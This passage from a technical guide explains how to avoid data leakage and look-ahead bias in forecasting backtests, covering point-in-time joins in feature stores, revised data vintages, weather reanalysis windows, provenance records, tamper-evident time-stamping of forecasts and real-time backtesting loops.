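With any of these methods, the company can record the date of each erasure and the number of rows it affected without recording the person's identity. If a rerun no longer matches the original forecast, someone can then check whether an erasure explains the difference before looking for a fault in the pipeline.

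## Joining inputs as they were known on the forecast date

An as-of query returns the data known on one date, which is enough to make a single forecast. But a model is trained on many past cases, each with its own date. Feathr's *Point-in-time Correctness and Point-in-time Join*, from the manual of an open-source feature store, distinguishes cases that all share a date from cases that don't. If they share one, a program can restore the whole input table to that date. Otherwise, it needs an *as-of join*, which gives each row the latest value known on that row's date.

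### An as-of join by hand

Suppose a firm wants to predict how much each customer will order next month. Its *labels* are past cases with known outcomes, each with a customer and a forecast date. Its *features*, or inputs, are the customer's average weekly orders over the preceding four weeks. For a label with customer e and forecast date t, and a maximum age m for the input, the join has four steps:

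1. Take the feature rows for e.
2. Discard rows dated after t.
3. Discard rows dated before t − m.
4. Take the latest of the remaining rows, or leave the input empty if there are none.

Each feature in this invented example has two dates. The event date is the last day the average covers, and the creation date is the day the firm computed it.

| Row | Customer | Event date | Creation date | Average weekly orders |
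|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C7 | 1 March 2026 | 2 March | 40 |
| 2 | C7 | 4 March 2026 | 6 March | 46 |
| 3 | C7 | 15 March 2026 | 16 March | 44 |
| 4 | C7 | 15 March 2026 | 2 April | 52 |
| 5 | C7 | 22 March 2026 | 23 March | 50 |
| 6 | C8 | 1 February 2026 | 2 February | 12 |

Row 4 corrects row 3 after some orders from early March arrived late. The maximum age is 14 days. The join first uses only the event date.

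For C7 on 5 March, rows 1 and 2 are both early enough and row 2 is later, so the input is 46. For C7 on 20 March, row 5 is too late and rows 1 and 2 are too old. Rows 3 and 4 have the same event date, so a program that breaks ties by taking the newest row will choose row 4, and the input is 52. C8's only row is 47 days old on 20 March, so its input stays empty.

Both of C7's values are leaks. The firm computed row 2 a day after the forecast date of 5 March, and row 4 almost two weeks after the forecast date of 20 March. Adding a condition on the creation date removes them:

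| Label | Event date only | Event date and creation date |
|---|---|---|
| C7 on 5 March | 46 (row 2) | 40 (row 1) |
| C7 on 20 March | 52 (row 4) | 44 (row 3) |
| C8 on 20 March | empty | empty |

In PostgreSQL, the second version of the join looks like this:

```sql
SELECT l.customer_id, l.forecast_date, f.avg_orders
FROM   labels l
LEFT JOIN LATERAL (
         SELECT avg_orders
         FROM   features
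         WHERE  customer_id = l.customer_id
           AND  event_date <= l.forecast_date
           AND  event_date >= l.forecast_date - 14
           AND  created_on <= l.forecast_date
         ORDER BY event_date DESC, created_on DESC
         FETCH FIRST 1 ROW ONLY) f ON TRUE;
```

The maximum age can also make training inputs differ from live ones. According to Microsoft's *Point-in-time support using time series feature tables*, Databricks' feature store applies the limit in training and bulk scoring, but always uses the latest value, however old, when it serves single predictions live. A model trained with the 14-day limit would learn from an empty input for C8 but receive the 47-day-old value in live use.

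### Why event time alone is not enough

Feature stores commonly join on the event date alone. In an example on Microsoft's page, a model uses sensor readings to predict whether someone is in a room. A carbon dioxide reading from 8:52 must not be joined to an observation made at 8:50, and a single timestamp is enough to prevent this. That works because sensor readings are available almost immediately, but it fails for a four-week average computed or corrected later.

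The Databricks function `backfill_features()` recomputes stored features for chosen past periods, for example after someone corrects the source data. This makes the history more accurate, but the recomputed values describe old dates, so a join on event time will give them to forecasts made before the correction.

Feast, an open-source feature store, has the same default. Feast's *Point-in-time joins* explains that if two rows share an event time, the software returns the one created later, even if it was created after the label's date. This is why row 4 was selected above. So even if a team records creation times carefully, its join may use them only to pick the latest correction.

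To prevent this, users can set `filter_by_created_timestamp=True`, which also requires the creation time to be at or before the label's time. Feast added the option after version 0.46, since it does not appear in that version's manual. It is also missing from the changes that Feast (2026) listed for version 0.64.0, released on 13 June. Teams that built training sets with version 0.46 or earlier and had no filter of their own should check those sets for backfilled values.

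The option has several limits:

- It drops rows with an empty creation time. If a firm began to record creation times only last year, all its older features disappear from the join.
- Some of the databases that Feast can read from don't support it yet. With those, Feast stops with an error, which is safer than ignoring the setting.
- It assumes that the creation time is when the live model could first have read the value. A bulk load breaks this assumption, as it does for transaction time.
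- It cannot bring back a value that the firm overwrote. If row 4 had replaced row 3 instead of joining it in the table, the filter would correctly reject 52, but 44 would be gone and the input would be empty.

A database can supply the creation time, which avoids errors from the clocks of the programs that send it data. Snowflake's *Row timestamps for pipeline latency and event tracking (General availability)* (February 2026) announced a column that records when each row last changed, with timestamps that follow the order in which changes were committed. But the column keeps only the time of the last change, so an old value edited today will look as if it arrived today.

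Tecton, a commercial feature store, calculates the availability time instead of recording it. According to Tecton's *Construct Training Data*, the software joins on an "effective timestamp", the earliest time at which the live model could have received the feature. For features computed in batches, this is the scheduled start of the job plus any delay that the user has set. In an example from Tecton's *incorrect get historical features results*, a request for 01:00 on 3 July returns the features for 1 July, because the job that computes those for 2 July does not run until 02:00. Users evidently take this for a bug, since the example comes from a troubleshooting page, but the live model would have received the same features. Because the calculation uses the scheduled time, if the job failed one night and somebody reran it at noon, the join would still treat the features as available from 02:00.

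Feathr's example records dates but not times, and gives each label the feature from the same day. If the firm computes its features at the end of each day, the input for a customer who orders at noon includes that order.

### Merging archives revised on different days

A forecast often uses several sources, each revised on its own timetable. CMU Delphi merges its archive of doctors' visits with one of COVID-19 case rates using a function called `epix_merge`. These are the first merged rows for California on 1 June 2020:

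| Version | Visits for COVID-like illness, % | Cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June 2020 | no value | 6.63 |
| 6 June 2020 | 2.1401 | 6.63 |
| 7 June 2020 | 2.1401 | 6.63 |
| 8 June 2020 | 2.1404 | 6.63 |
| 9 June 2020 | 2.1144 | 6.63 |

An ordinary join that matched place, date and version would drop 7 June, because the archive of visits has no version from that day. The merge therefore includes each version date that occurs in either archive and carries the last known value forward in the other. If x and y are the two sources, the merged row for place p, valid date v and version s contains

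( x(p, v, s₁), y(p, v, s₂) ),

where s₁ and s₂ are the latest versions of each at or before s. An as-of query on the merged archive then gives the same answer as two separate as-of queries joined on place and date. Separate queries are simpler for one forecast date, and merging once saves work when a backtest has hundreds.

Carrying values forward is safe only up to the last date that both archives cover. If the case archive ends on 1 December and the visits archive ends on 15 December, the case rates in the merged table will look as if they went unrevised for two weeks. Another easy mistake is to merge a full archive of one source with the latest download of another, which fills half of each row with finalised data.

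### Inputs calculated from later data

A row's value may have been calculated from later data even when both its dates look right. Kaufman and colleagues, whose 2012 definition of leakage appears in the first section, proposed a rule that also covers this case. Whoever collects the data tags each observation as legitimate or not for predicting a given target, and the modeller builds inputs only from the legitimate ones. In forecasting, an observation is legitimate if the forecaster could have had it when making the prediction.

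The rule is sound, but it relies on the person doing the tagging, and a calculation can mix legitimate and illegitimate observations. Fonseca's later test covers the whole calculation instead of each input. Someone changes the future data and checks that the forecast stays the same.

**Smoothing.** Epidemiologists often replace daily counts with a seven-day average to remove the weekly pattern. A *trailing* average covers the day itself and the six days before it. A *centred* average covers three days on either side, so nobody can compute it until at least three days later. Suppose a county has 100 cases a day up to Thursday and 170 a day from Friday. Thursday's trailing average is 100, but its centred average is

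(4 × 100 + 3 × 170) / 7 = 130.

A model that reads the centred average as Thursday's value will seem to predict Friday's rise.

Statisticians seasonally adjust a monthly series by dividing each figure by a factor that shows how high that month usually is. They estimate the factors from the whole series, so new data can change past adjusted figures even when the original figures aren't revised. Suppose a shop sold 120 units in December 2023, when Decembers had typically been 20% above average. The adjusted figure was 120 / 1.2 = 100. If two weaker Decembers then lower the estimated factor to 1.1, the adjusted figure for December 2023 rises to about 109. A backtest should use the vintage of the adjusted series that was available on the forecast date. If that vintage no longer exists, the forecaster can redo the adjustment for each forecast date, using only the unadjusted data available by then.

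**Scaling.** Many models work better if the programmer subtracts each input's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If monthly sales were 100 throughout 2024 and 200 throughout 2025, the mean over both years is 150 and the standard deviation is 50. Every month of 2024 then has a scaled value of −1, which marks it as low only because the mean includes 2025 sales that nobody knew at the time. The programmer should calculate both statistics from data available by each forecast date, or fix them using an early period. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper on Google DeepMind's weather model, describes scaling inputs with fixed statistics from 1979 to 2015.

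*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. It sorts the errors into eight types, including temporal leakage and processing the training and test data together. Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. After they corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better.

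Their count shows that leakage is widespread but gives no rate, because it covers only papers already known to have errors. More recent work has also found leakage in shared benchmarks, which can distort every result obtained with those benchmarks. For example, Wang and colleagues reported wrongly dated answers in 2026.

**Survivors.** The list of cases can leak even if every number in it is right. Suppose an investor tests a strategy on 100 companies that were trading in January 2016. Over the year, 90 of them return 8% on average and 10 go bankrupt, which costs their shareholders everything. The average return is

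(90 × 8% − 10 × 100%) / 100 = −2.8%.

If she takes her list from a database that has dropped the bankrupt companies, she will measure 8%. This error is called *survivorship bias*. Filtering prices or accounts by date will not remove it, because the missing companies have no rows to filter. The remedy is to store membership of the list as an attribute with its own history and run an as-of query on it for each forecast date.

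### Weather models that start from a reanalysis

Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a *reanalysis* made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It combines old observations with a physical model of the atmosphere to estimate the weather around the world for every hour since 1940. An estimate labeled noon uses observations from both before and after noon, within a period called the *assimilation window*.

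*On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) gives ERA5's window for noon UTC as 09:00 to 21:00. ECMWF's live forecasts cannot wait that long and use a window from 09:00 to 15:00. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) lists how far ahead each looks at the four usual starting times:

| Start of the forecast (UTC) | ERA5 | ECMWF's live system |
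|---|---|---|
| 00:00 and 12:00 | 9 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |
| 06:00 and 18:00 | 3 hours ahead | 3 hours ahead |

Early papers on Pangu-Weather, an AI model, started its forecasts from the ERA5 reanalysis and compared them with ECMWF's live forecasts. For forecasts starting at noon, this gave Pangu-Weather six more hours of observations. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* compared forecasts from the same physical model using the two observation windows and put the advantage at about six hours of forecast skill, so a 30-hour forecast with the extra observations would be about as good as a 24-hour forecast without them.

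The GraphCast paper dealt with the difference by starting its comparisons at 06:00 and 18:00, when both models' inputs include observations from up to three hours after the start time. ECMWF's forecasts from those times ended after 3.75 days, so for longer ranges the comparison used ECMWF forecasts that had started six hours earlier. According to *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, GraphCast's developers found that unequal windows had a small effect, particularly at long range. This may be consistent with the six-hour estimate, since six hours is a much smaller share of a ten-day forecast than of a one-day forecast.

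*WeatherBench 2* (2023), a benchmark for AI weather models, instead gives the physical model the same advantage by including forecasts that ECMWF ran from ERA5 at 00:00 and 12:00. The AI and physical models then start from the same information, but ECMWF made these forecasts with an older version of its model at lower resolution, so they probably understate what physical models can do.

The remaining option is to start the AI model from ECMWF's live estimates, as anyone using it in real time would have to. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* did this with Pangu-Weather for the winter of 2018–19. Pangu-Weather was about as accurate as ECMWF's main forecast for the first three days. From then until day ten, it was slightly more accurate than the main forecast but clearly less accurate than the average of ECMWF's *ensemble*, a set of forecasts from slightly different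 starting conditions.

This test may be a little unfair to the AI model, which was trained on ERA5 and receives a slightly different kind of input here. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes the same problem in live use, where small initial differences can grow as the model feeds its own output back in. A drop in accuracy after switching from ERA5 to live estimates therefore has two possible causes, the loss of future observations and the unfamiliar input. Only the first reflects look-ahead bias, but both affect live forecasts.

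### When nobody recorded the availability time

If an old data set has only valid times, the usual remedy is to assume a *publication lag*, a fixed delay L between the end of the period that a value describes and its publication:

assumed availability time = valid time + L

Some feature stores build this rule into the join. In Azure's feature store, the user estimates a `source_delay`, and the join takes the latest value that is at least that old (Microsoft, *Offline feature retrieval using a point-in-time join*). The default delay is zero, so a user who doesn't set it assumes instant publication.

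A lag that is too short lets in values that had not yet been published, as it would have with the GDP figure that BEA delayed in 2025, while a longer lag can hide values that a forecaster would have had. Breitschwerdt (2015), in *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals*, compared both errors using company accounts. He worked for S&P Capital IQ, which had an interest in showing that lags work badly because it sells point-in-time data.

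His example is Siemens, whose financial year ended on 30 September 2012. It announced an operating income of €7,044 million on 8 November, published audited accounts with €6,929 million on 28 November, and restated the figure as €6,372 million a year later. The table compares what was public on four dates with what a researcher would get from an ordinary database downloaded in September 2013, in millions of euros:

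| Date in the backtest | Public figure | With a 45-day lag | With a 75-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2012 | none | none | none |
| 15 November 2012 | 7,044 | 6,929 | none |
| 30 November 2012 | 6,929 | 6,929 | none |
| 31 December 2012 | 6,929 | 6,929 | 6,929 |

With the 45-day lag, the audited figure leaks into the backtest on 15 November, 13 days before Siemens published it. The 75-day lag avoids the leak but withholds all the year's results until mid-December, more than a month after the announcement. If the researcher downloads the database in September 2014, both lags return €6,372 million for 2012, a figure not yet known in 2012, because a lag changes when a value appears in the backtest but not which version appears.

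Breitschwerdt then ran backtests from the end of 1999 to September 2014. Each ranked companies by one or two measures of profitability, bought the top-ranked shares and bet against the bottom-ranked ones. He chose the companies by their market value in each year, not from a list made at the end. For the 1,000 largest US companies, lags did little harm. Only 4 of 24 tests with lags differed from the point-in-time result by 0.05 percentage points a month or more.

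The results were worse for the next 2,000 US companies. In every test, a two-month lag overstated returns, by up to 0.15 percentage points a month, and a three-month lag understated them, by up to 0.14. Both lags were applied to the same restated accounts, so the results differ only because of timing. The filing rules probably explain part of the error. At the time of the study, the largest US companies had 60 days to file annual accounts and the smallest had 90, so two months was too short for many small companies and three months was too long for those that filed early.

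Elsewhere, a longer lag did not reliably give more cautious estimates. In Europe, 40 of 48 lagged tests overstated returns, while in Japan 71% of the lagged results were lower than the point-in-time ones. A lag could also change which strategy looked best. Among the 1,000 largest European companies, a strategy that ranked companies by earnings relative to share price returned 335% over the whole period with point-in-time data, while one that ranked them by cash flow relative to invested capital returned 252%. With a three-month lag, the first strategy returned 275% and the second 315%. None of these returns account for trading costs.

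S&P's dates record when a company published its accounts, not when S&P added them to its database. A backtest of a fund that relied on S&P's data would need to add the delay between the two.

A forecaster who must assume a publication lag can estimate it from recent years with recorded publication dates, separately for each country, type of report and size of company. The lag should cover nearly all the delays, since about half of all values will take longer than the median. Delays may have been longer in earlier years. In Breitschwerdt's data, US companies took about 54 days to publish in 1997, and by 2014 the larger ones took about 39. Repeating the backtest with a shorter and a longer lag shows how much the result depends on the assumed lag, but it does not show the effect of restatements. Of the companies he examined in developed markets, 78% changed their audited annual revenue at least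 once within 400 days.

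## Tracing a forecast back to its data, code and model

A backtest can use the right value for every date and still give a different result when repeated. In the last section's example, the correct input for customer C7 on 20 March 2026 was an average of 44 orders a week. Suppose the firm's model used this to forecast 190 orders for April, but a rerun in September gives 197. The input is still 44, so something else must have changed.

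Someone may have fixed a bug, updated a software library or edited the query that selects the training cases. Many models start training from random numbers, so retraining one with a different *seed*, the number that fixes the random sequence, gives slightly different forecasts. If another company hosts the model, as with many language models, that company may have replaced the model without changing its name. Most seriously, the firm may have retrained the model on orders up to August, in which case the rerun contains temporal leakage even though its input is correct.

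### The graph of one forecast

Finding the cause requires a provenance record that covers the code and model as well as the data. The web standard for such records, W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), has three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file. An *activity* happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

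Named relations connect them. For the forecast of 20 March, the graph might have these links:

| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 190 orders | wasGeneratedBy | Forecasting run on 20 March |
| Forecasting run | used | Input table as known on 20 March |
| Forecasting run | used | Model version 7 |
| Model version 7 | wasGeneratedBy | Training run on 2 March |
| Training run | used | Training table as known on 2 March |
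| Forecasting run | wasAssociatedWith | The firm's scheduling program |
| Scheduling program | actedOnBehalfOf | The forecasting team |
| Forecast of 190 orders | wasDerivedFrom | Input table and model version 7 |

The links point backwards in time, so an auditor can follow them from the forecast to the input table in two steps and to the training table in four. She needs to check both tables for values that became available after the forecast date. The link between a run and its agent can identify the code as a *plan*, W3C's term for the steps an agent intends to follow.

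The graph is only useful if each version of a table is a separate entity. W3C gives the example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge. The car in Boston and the car in Cambridge can be two entities, and the drive uses the first and generates the second. Similarly, a nightly load uses yesterday's version of a table and generates today's. With a single entity called "features", the graph could not show whether the model read C7's original value of 44 or the later correction to 52.

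Using something does not prove that it affected the result. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. A forecasting program may likewise load a table of competitors' prices and ignore it. The W3C standard does not specify how to establish a derivation. In an audit for leakage, it is safer to suspect every table the run read until that table passes Fonseca's test of changing the later data.

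### From single values to whole tables

This graph shows which table the run read, but not which row supplied C7's 44. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) reviews methods for tracing a single query result and explains them with the example of a travel website. One of the site's tables lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. The results of a query for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat tours include BayTours, which has boat tours in Santa Cruz and Monterey.

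- *Why-provenance* consists of sets of rows that are each enough to put BayTours in the answer. Here there are two, the agency's row with the Santa Cruz tour and the agency's row with the Monterey tour. BayTours would stay in the answer if it cancelled either tour.
- *How-provenance* is a formula for the way the rows combine. It multiplies rows that the query joins and adds alternatives. If a is the agency's row and s and m are the two tours, the formula is a × s + a × m. A squared term would mean that the query used the same row twice.
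- *Where-provenance* is the cell from which the query copied a value. The phone number came from the agencies table.

All three can change when someone rewrites a query without changing its answer. For example, both tables contain the agency's name, so the name's where-provenance depends on which table the query takes it from.

For C7, where-provenance leads to the row of the feature table that contains 44 and stops there, because the firm calculated that average from many orders and did not copy it from one cell. The answer to an as-of query also depends on missing rows. The query returned 44 only because the correction to 52 had not yet arrived, so an auditor needs the query and its cut-off date as well as the rows it returned.

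ProvSQL, an extension for PostgreSQL, can label each value in a query's result with the cell it came from, but according to ProvSQL's *Where-Provenance*, this is off by default because it slows down every query.

*Lineage* between whole tables is easier to record. OpenLineage, an open format for recording it, uses three terms: a *job* is a process such as a script that runs every day, a *run* is one execution of that job, and a *dataset* is usually a table. According to OpenLineage's *Object Model*, the system running the job normally sends a message when a run starts and another when it finishes. These messages list the run's inputs and outputs. Optional fields called *facets* can add the code version, the SQL query, the scheduled time and the version of each dataset.

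An audit depends on those optional fields. Without a dataset version, the lineage shows only that a run in March read a table called `features`, whose contents may have changed by September. OpenLineage can record a version only if the storage system assigns one, such as an Iceberg snapshot number, and that number is useless once the snapshot has expired. As with Tecton's joins, the scheduled time can be misleading if a job ran late, so the timestamps to check are those on the start and finish messages.

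Lineage records can also show links that do not exist. In an example from OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet*, one job reads a table of customers and a table of orders, and writes a separate summary of each. Software that assumes every input feeds every output will draw four links, although only two are real. If the orders table contained a leak, an auditor would wrongly suspect the customer summary too. The facet avoids this problem by listing the sources of each output separately, and it can do the same for individual columns.

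### Citing data that keep changing

Lineage identifies a table, but a forecast usually depends on a selection from it. The Research Data Alliance, an international organisation that promotes data sharing, has a method for retrieving the exact selection later. *Precise, Actionable Reference to Dynamic Data* (Rauber and Parsons, 2025) sets out the method in 12 recommendations, revised from a 2015 version. The central idea is to store the query instead of a copy of its result.

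The method relies on a *cryptographic hash function*, which turns data of any length into a short code of fixed length, called a *hash*. Finding two different inputs with the same hash is computationally infeasible, so if two files have the same hash, their contents are almost certainly identical. The procedure is:

1. The archive keeps every version of the data, with the time at which each change became visible to users.
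2. When someone selects data worth citing, the archive sorts the rows in a fixed order and computes a hash of the result.
3. It saves the query with the time of execution and the hash, and gives it a permanent identifier.
4. To retrieve the data later, the archive runs the saved query against the data as they stood at the saved time, and compares the new hash with the old one.

The rows need a fixed order because reordering them changes the hash. When someone repeats a query, the archive returns the existing identifier if the result is unchanged and otherwise assigns a new one.

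Rauber and Parsons also advise limiting saved queries to operations that every system computes identically, such as selecting rows and columns. Even an average can depend on the software. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A database that sums a column in a different order after an upgrade may produce a different hash from the same data. It is better to save the query for the underlying rows and calculate the average afterwards.

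They reject version numbers that separate major changes from minor ones, because the archive cannot know which changes matter to a user. Correcting one typo can make a later result impossible to reproduce. They also say that archives must not replace this method with repeated exports, which waste space and make users wait for the next export before they can cite new data. An archive may still keep exports as an extra precaution. Forecasters also have good reason to save their own inputs, because a saved file still works after a publisher has closed or replaced its data service, as Delphi did in 2026.

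The time saved with the query is a transaction time, so the method reproduces what the archive held at that time, which may differ from what the public could have known. A firm that loaded old figures in bulk therefore has to query the current table and put the publication-time cut-off in the query, so that the archive saves the cut-off too.

When the archive moves to new software, it also has to convert the saved queries and check that they still give the same hashes. If the archive has had to erase some records, the hash will show that the result has changed, but the records can't be recovered from it.

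### A record for one forecast

Forecasting software often saves some of this information already. macroforecast's *Real-Time Vintages* describes output in which every forecast has an identifier for the vintage the model used and another for the vintage that supplied the outcome. Zoltar, an archive for forecasts in any field, requires less information about the data. According to *The Zoltar forecast archive* (Reich, Cornell and colleagues, 2020), each forecast must include its model, its registration time and a "time-zero", the date from which the forecast horizon is measured. The date of the data is optional, but without it nobody can tell which vintage to restore for a rerun.

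An identifier is only as good as the data behind it. macroforecast lets users supply their own source of vintages, and warns them not to keep processed inputs between runs if that source can return different data for the same request. A hash would detect such a change, so the record should contain both. This is a minimal record for C7's forecast, with shortened codes:

| Field | Example | What an auditor can test |
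|---|---|---|
| Forecast date | 20 March 2026, 09:00 UTC | Whether the outcome was still unknown |
| As-of date | 20 March 2026, 08:00 UTC | Whether the data cut-off came at or before the forecast date |
| Query identifier | Q-412 | Which data the model received |
| Data hash | 9f3c… | Whether a rerun of the query returns the same data |
| Code commit | 4b7e… | Whether the same code reproduces the forecast |
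| Model version | 7 | Whether the model's training data ended before the forecast date |
| Output | 190 orders in April 2026 | How accurate the forecast was, and whether a rerun matches it |
| Time of writing | 20 March 2026, 09:02 UTC | Whether the firm recorded the forecast before the outcome |

A *commit* is a saved version of the code in a version-control program such as Git. It should include the settings, the random seed and a list of the software libraries with their versions, because the code alone may not reproduce the forecast. The model version should link to a similar record of the training run, because the query and data hash above cover only the inputs to the forecast.

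With this record, the firm can narrow down why its rerun gave 197 instead of 190. It first reruns query Q-412 and compares the hashes. If they differ, someone has erased or altered part of the history. If they match, the firm restores the old code and model version and runs the forecast again. If the result is 190, a later change to the code or model caused the difference. The data should match exactly, but the forecast may differ in the last decimal places on another computer, so the firm needs to set a tolerance for the forecast.

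Such a rerun may be impossible with a language model that another company hosts. The provider can withdraw a version, and the same prompt can produce different answers even from the same version. The firm should therefore save the complete prompt and response. It should also record the exact version, because that determines the model's training cutoff.

A backtest needs the same fields. Its time of writing will be months or years after its forecast date, which distinguishes it from a forecast made at the time.

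### Showing that nobody altered the record

Someone who knows April's orders could still change 190 to a better number and adjust the time of writing. Storing a hash next to the record doesn't prevent this, because anyone who can edit the record can also replace its hash. A *hash chain* makes the change harder to hide by including the previous hash in each new one. For records r₁, r₂ and r₃ and a hash function H,

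h₁ = H(r₁), h₂ = H(r₂, h₁), h₃ = H(r₃, h₂).

Editing record r₁ changes its hash h₁ and therefore every hash after it. But the firm has all the records and could recompute the whole chain in seconds, so the chain is evidence that the records weren't altered only when someone outside the firm holds a copy of a recent hash.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a service for this purpose. A client sends only the hash, so the document stays private. The service adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a certificate. To stop the service from cheating, each certificate also contains details of the previous client's request, and the client later learns who made the next one. The service cannot back-date a document without altering certificates that other clients already hold. It cannot post-date one either, because it would need details of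 requests it has not yet received. It can cheat only by inventing a false chain too long for even the most suspicious challenger to check to the end.

Another of their schemes needs no central service. The document's hash selects k other users, seemingly at random, and each signs the hash together with the current time. If a fraction p of users would help a forger, the forger has to try about (1/p)ᵏ hashes before one selects only accomplices. If half of all users are corrupt and 40 signatures are required, that is about a trillion attempts.

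Publishing a hash widely makes it even harder to deny. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) reports that the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and shows one of its hashes printed in the *New York Times* in 2018.

One printed hash can cover any number of documents. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, arrange the documents' hashes in a *hash tree*, also called a *Merkle tree*, which combines them in pairs until one is left. For four documents with hashes a, b, c and d, the printed value is

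H( H(a, b), H(c, d) ).

The owner of the third document keeps d and H(a, b). She can combine them with her own c to recompute the printed value, which proves that her document was in the tree. For N documents, she needs about log₂ N hashes, or about 20 for a million documents.

Hash functions can become insecure as computers and attacks improve, so a record that has to last decades needs a new stamp before the old method fails. Bayer and colleagues explain that the new stamp has to cover the document and its old certificate together. The 1991 paper had mistakenly suggested renewing the certificate alone, which would let someone who later learned to construct two documents with the same old hash substitute one for the other.

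These methods prove that a document existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since, but its owner could have written it long before. Including something unpredictable, such as that day's share prices, shows that the document is no older than that day. A forecast record includes such evidence automatically if its data hash covers figures that first appeared that morning.

Hashing a forecast may not keep it secret if there are few possible answers. If a firm publishes the hash of a whole-number percentage, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and find the match. Adding a long random number to the record before hashing it prevents this, but the firm has to keep that number to prove its forecast later.

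### Depositing forecasts before the outcome

A forecaster with no need for secrecy can publish the forecast in an archive that someone else runs. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the largest examples. The hub opened in April 2020, and by 3 May 2022 it held 6,633 files with more than 92 million predictions from 110 models. Teams submitted their files through GitHub, a public website for code, so anyone can check when a forecast arrived.

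The hub's software rejected any file that arrived more than two days after its creation date. It took that date from the file name, which the team chose, so the check limited how far a team could back-date a forecast, but only the arrival time was independent evidence. The current hubverse software for forecast hubs also includes a function that checks submission times.

Forecasts with the same label could rest on different amounts of information. For all forecasts submitted from Tuesday 6 October to Monday 12 October 2020, "1 week ahead" meant the week of 11 to 17 October. A team that submitted on Monday had six more days of news than one that submitted on Tuesday, and the forecast week had already begun. Comparing the forecasts fairly requires their submission times as well as their labels.

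The hub accepted occasional late forecasts until January 2021, and after that made exceptions for new teams and for bugs. A team correcting a bug had to declare that it had used only data available at the time of the original submission, and the hub had to trust that declaration. Both the original and corrected forecasts stayed in the archive. New teams could add old forecasts if they had public evidence of when those forecasts were made, such as a GitHub commit history. Git takes a commit's date from the author's computer, so the time the commit reached a public server is better evidence.

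Each week, the hub combined the teams' forecasts into one. From February 2021, it also labelled the exact version of the archive it used, so those inputs can still be identified after later corrections. The archive shows what each team forecast and when, but it is often not enough to reproduce a forecast, because the hub did not store the models' code and teams could choose whether to list their data sources.

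Depositing records early does not show that the data were right. A perfect record of a forecast made on 7 May 2020 would confirm that the model received Delphi's estimate for Pennsylvania as it stood that day, but that estimate was later revised to more than double its original value.

A time-stamp does not show that the forecaster kept the failed forecasts either. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions. A firm could time-stamp all of them privately and reveal only the set that turned out to be correct, with a genuine stamp. Public archives make this harder because everyone can see the other attempts. The COVID-19 hub also had each team name one primary model and evaluated only that model. A private firm could number its forecasts and link them in one chain, so that leaving one out would break the chain. It could still keep a second chain in secret, unless it announces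 in advance which chain counts and what it will forecast.

An archive also has to outlast the project that fills it. *A community convention for ecological forecasting* (Dietze, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) separates the quick release of forecasts from their long-term storage, and gives guidance on archiving the code too. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for forecasts by AI systems, has funding until mid-2027, and its maintainers plan to leave its data on GitHub if the money runs out. They also publish later changes to its recorded outcomes and rankings there.

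Depositing a forecast before anyone can know the outcome rules out leakage of that outcome, however poor the forecaster's own records are. But a new method for forecasting recessions might need decades to build a track record this way. A researcher who wants an answer sooner has to test the method on past data. As Reich and colleagues point out, an archive of forecasts cannot keep later information out of such a test, and the researcher still needs the data vintages.

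## Running a backtest on vintages and choosing what to score against

Once a researcher has the vintages, the backtest itself is a short loop:

```text
for each forecast date t:
    data     = the vintage of date t
    model    = a model chosen and fitted using only data
    forecast = the model's prediction for the target period
    store t, the target period, the forecast and the vintage's identifier

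for each stored forecast:
    outcome  = the value for the target period in the target vintage
    error    = outcome − forecast
```

The *target vintage* is the version of the outcome against which she scores the forecasts. Because the loop stores every forecast before scoring any, she can try several target vintages without running the models again. The usual summary of N errors is the *root-mean-squared error*,

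RMSE = √( (e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N ),

which is in the same units as the forecasts and gives large errors extra weight.

Croushore and Stark ran this loop in their 2001 paper to forecast US output growth. They began with the vintage of November 1965, fitted a model to growth from the second quarter of 1948 to the third quarter of 1965, and forecast average growth over the next four quarters. Then they moved to the next quarter's vintage, which had one more observation and any revisions to the old ones, and fitted the model again. They repeated this through the 1990s.

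To measure how much the revisions mattered, they repeated the exercise with finalised data, the August 1999 vintage. They cut the data off at the same quarters as before, so the model still had no data from later periods. If both runs use the same target vintage, any difference between their errors comes from revisions alone. Economists call the data in the first run *real-time data*.

The choice of model also belongs inside the backtest loop. Stark and Croushore tested this in a companion paper, *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001). They used a standard formula, the Akaike information criterion, to choose how many past quarters of growth the model should use. The number ranged from one to five and sometimes differed between real-time and finalised data. A second formula, which penalises extra quarters more heavily, was less sensitive to revisions. Choosing a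 model on today's data before testing it on vintages lets some later information into the backtest. Some hindsight is unavoidable, because a researcher today knows which kinds of model have worked since 1965.

### Which version of the outcome counts

The first official figure for US output growth in the first quarter of 1977 was 5.2% at an annual rate. Stark and Croushore list ten later values, some of which appear below with the error of an imaginary forecast of 7%:

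| Vintage | Growth in the first quarter of 1977, % | Error of a 7% forecast |
|---|---|---|
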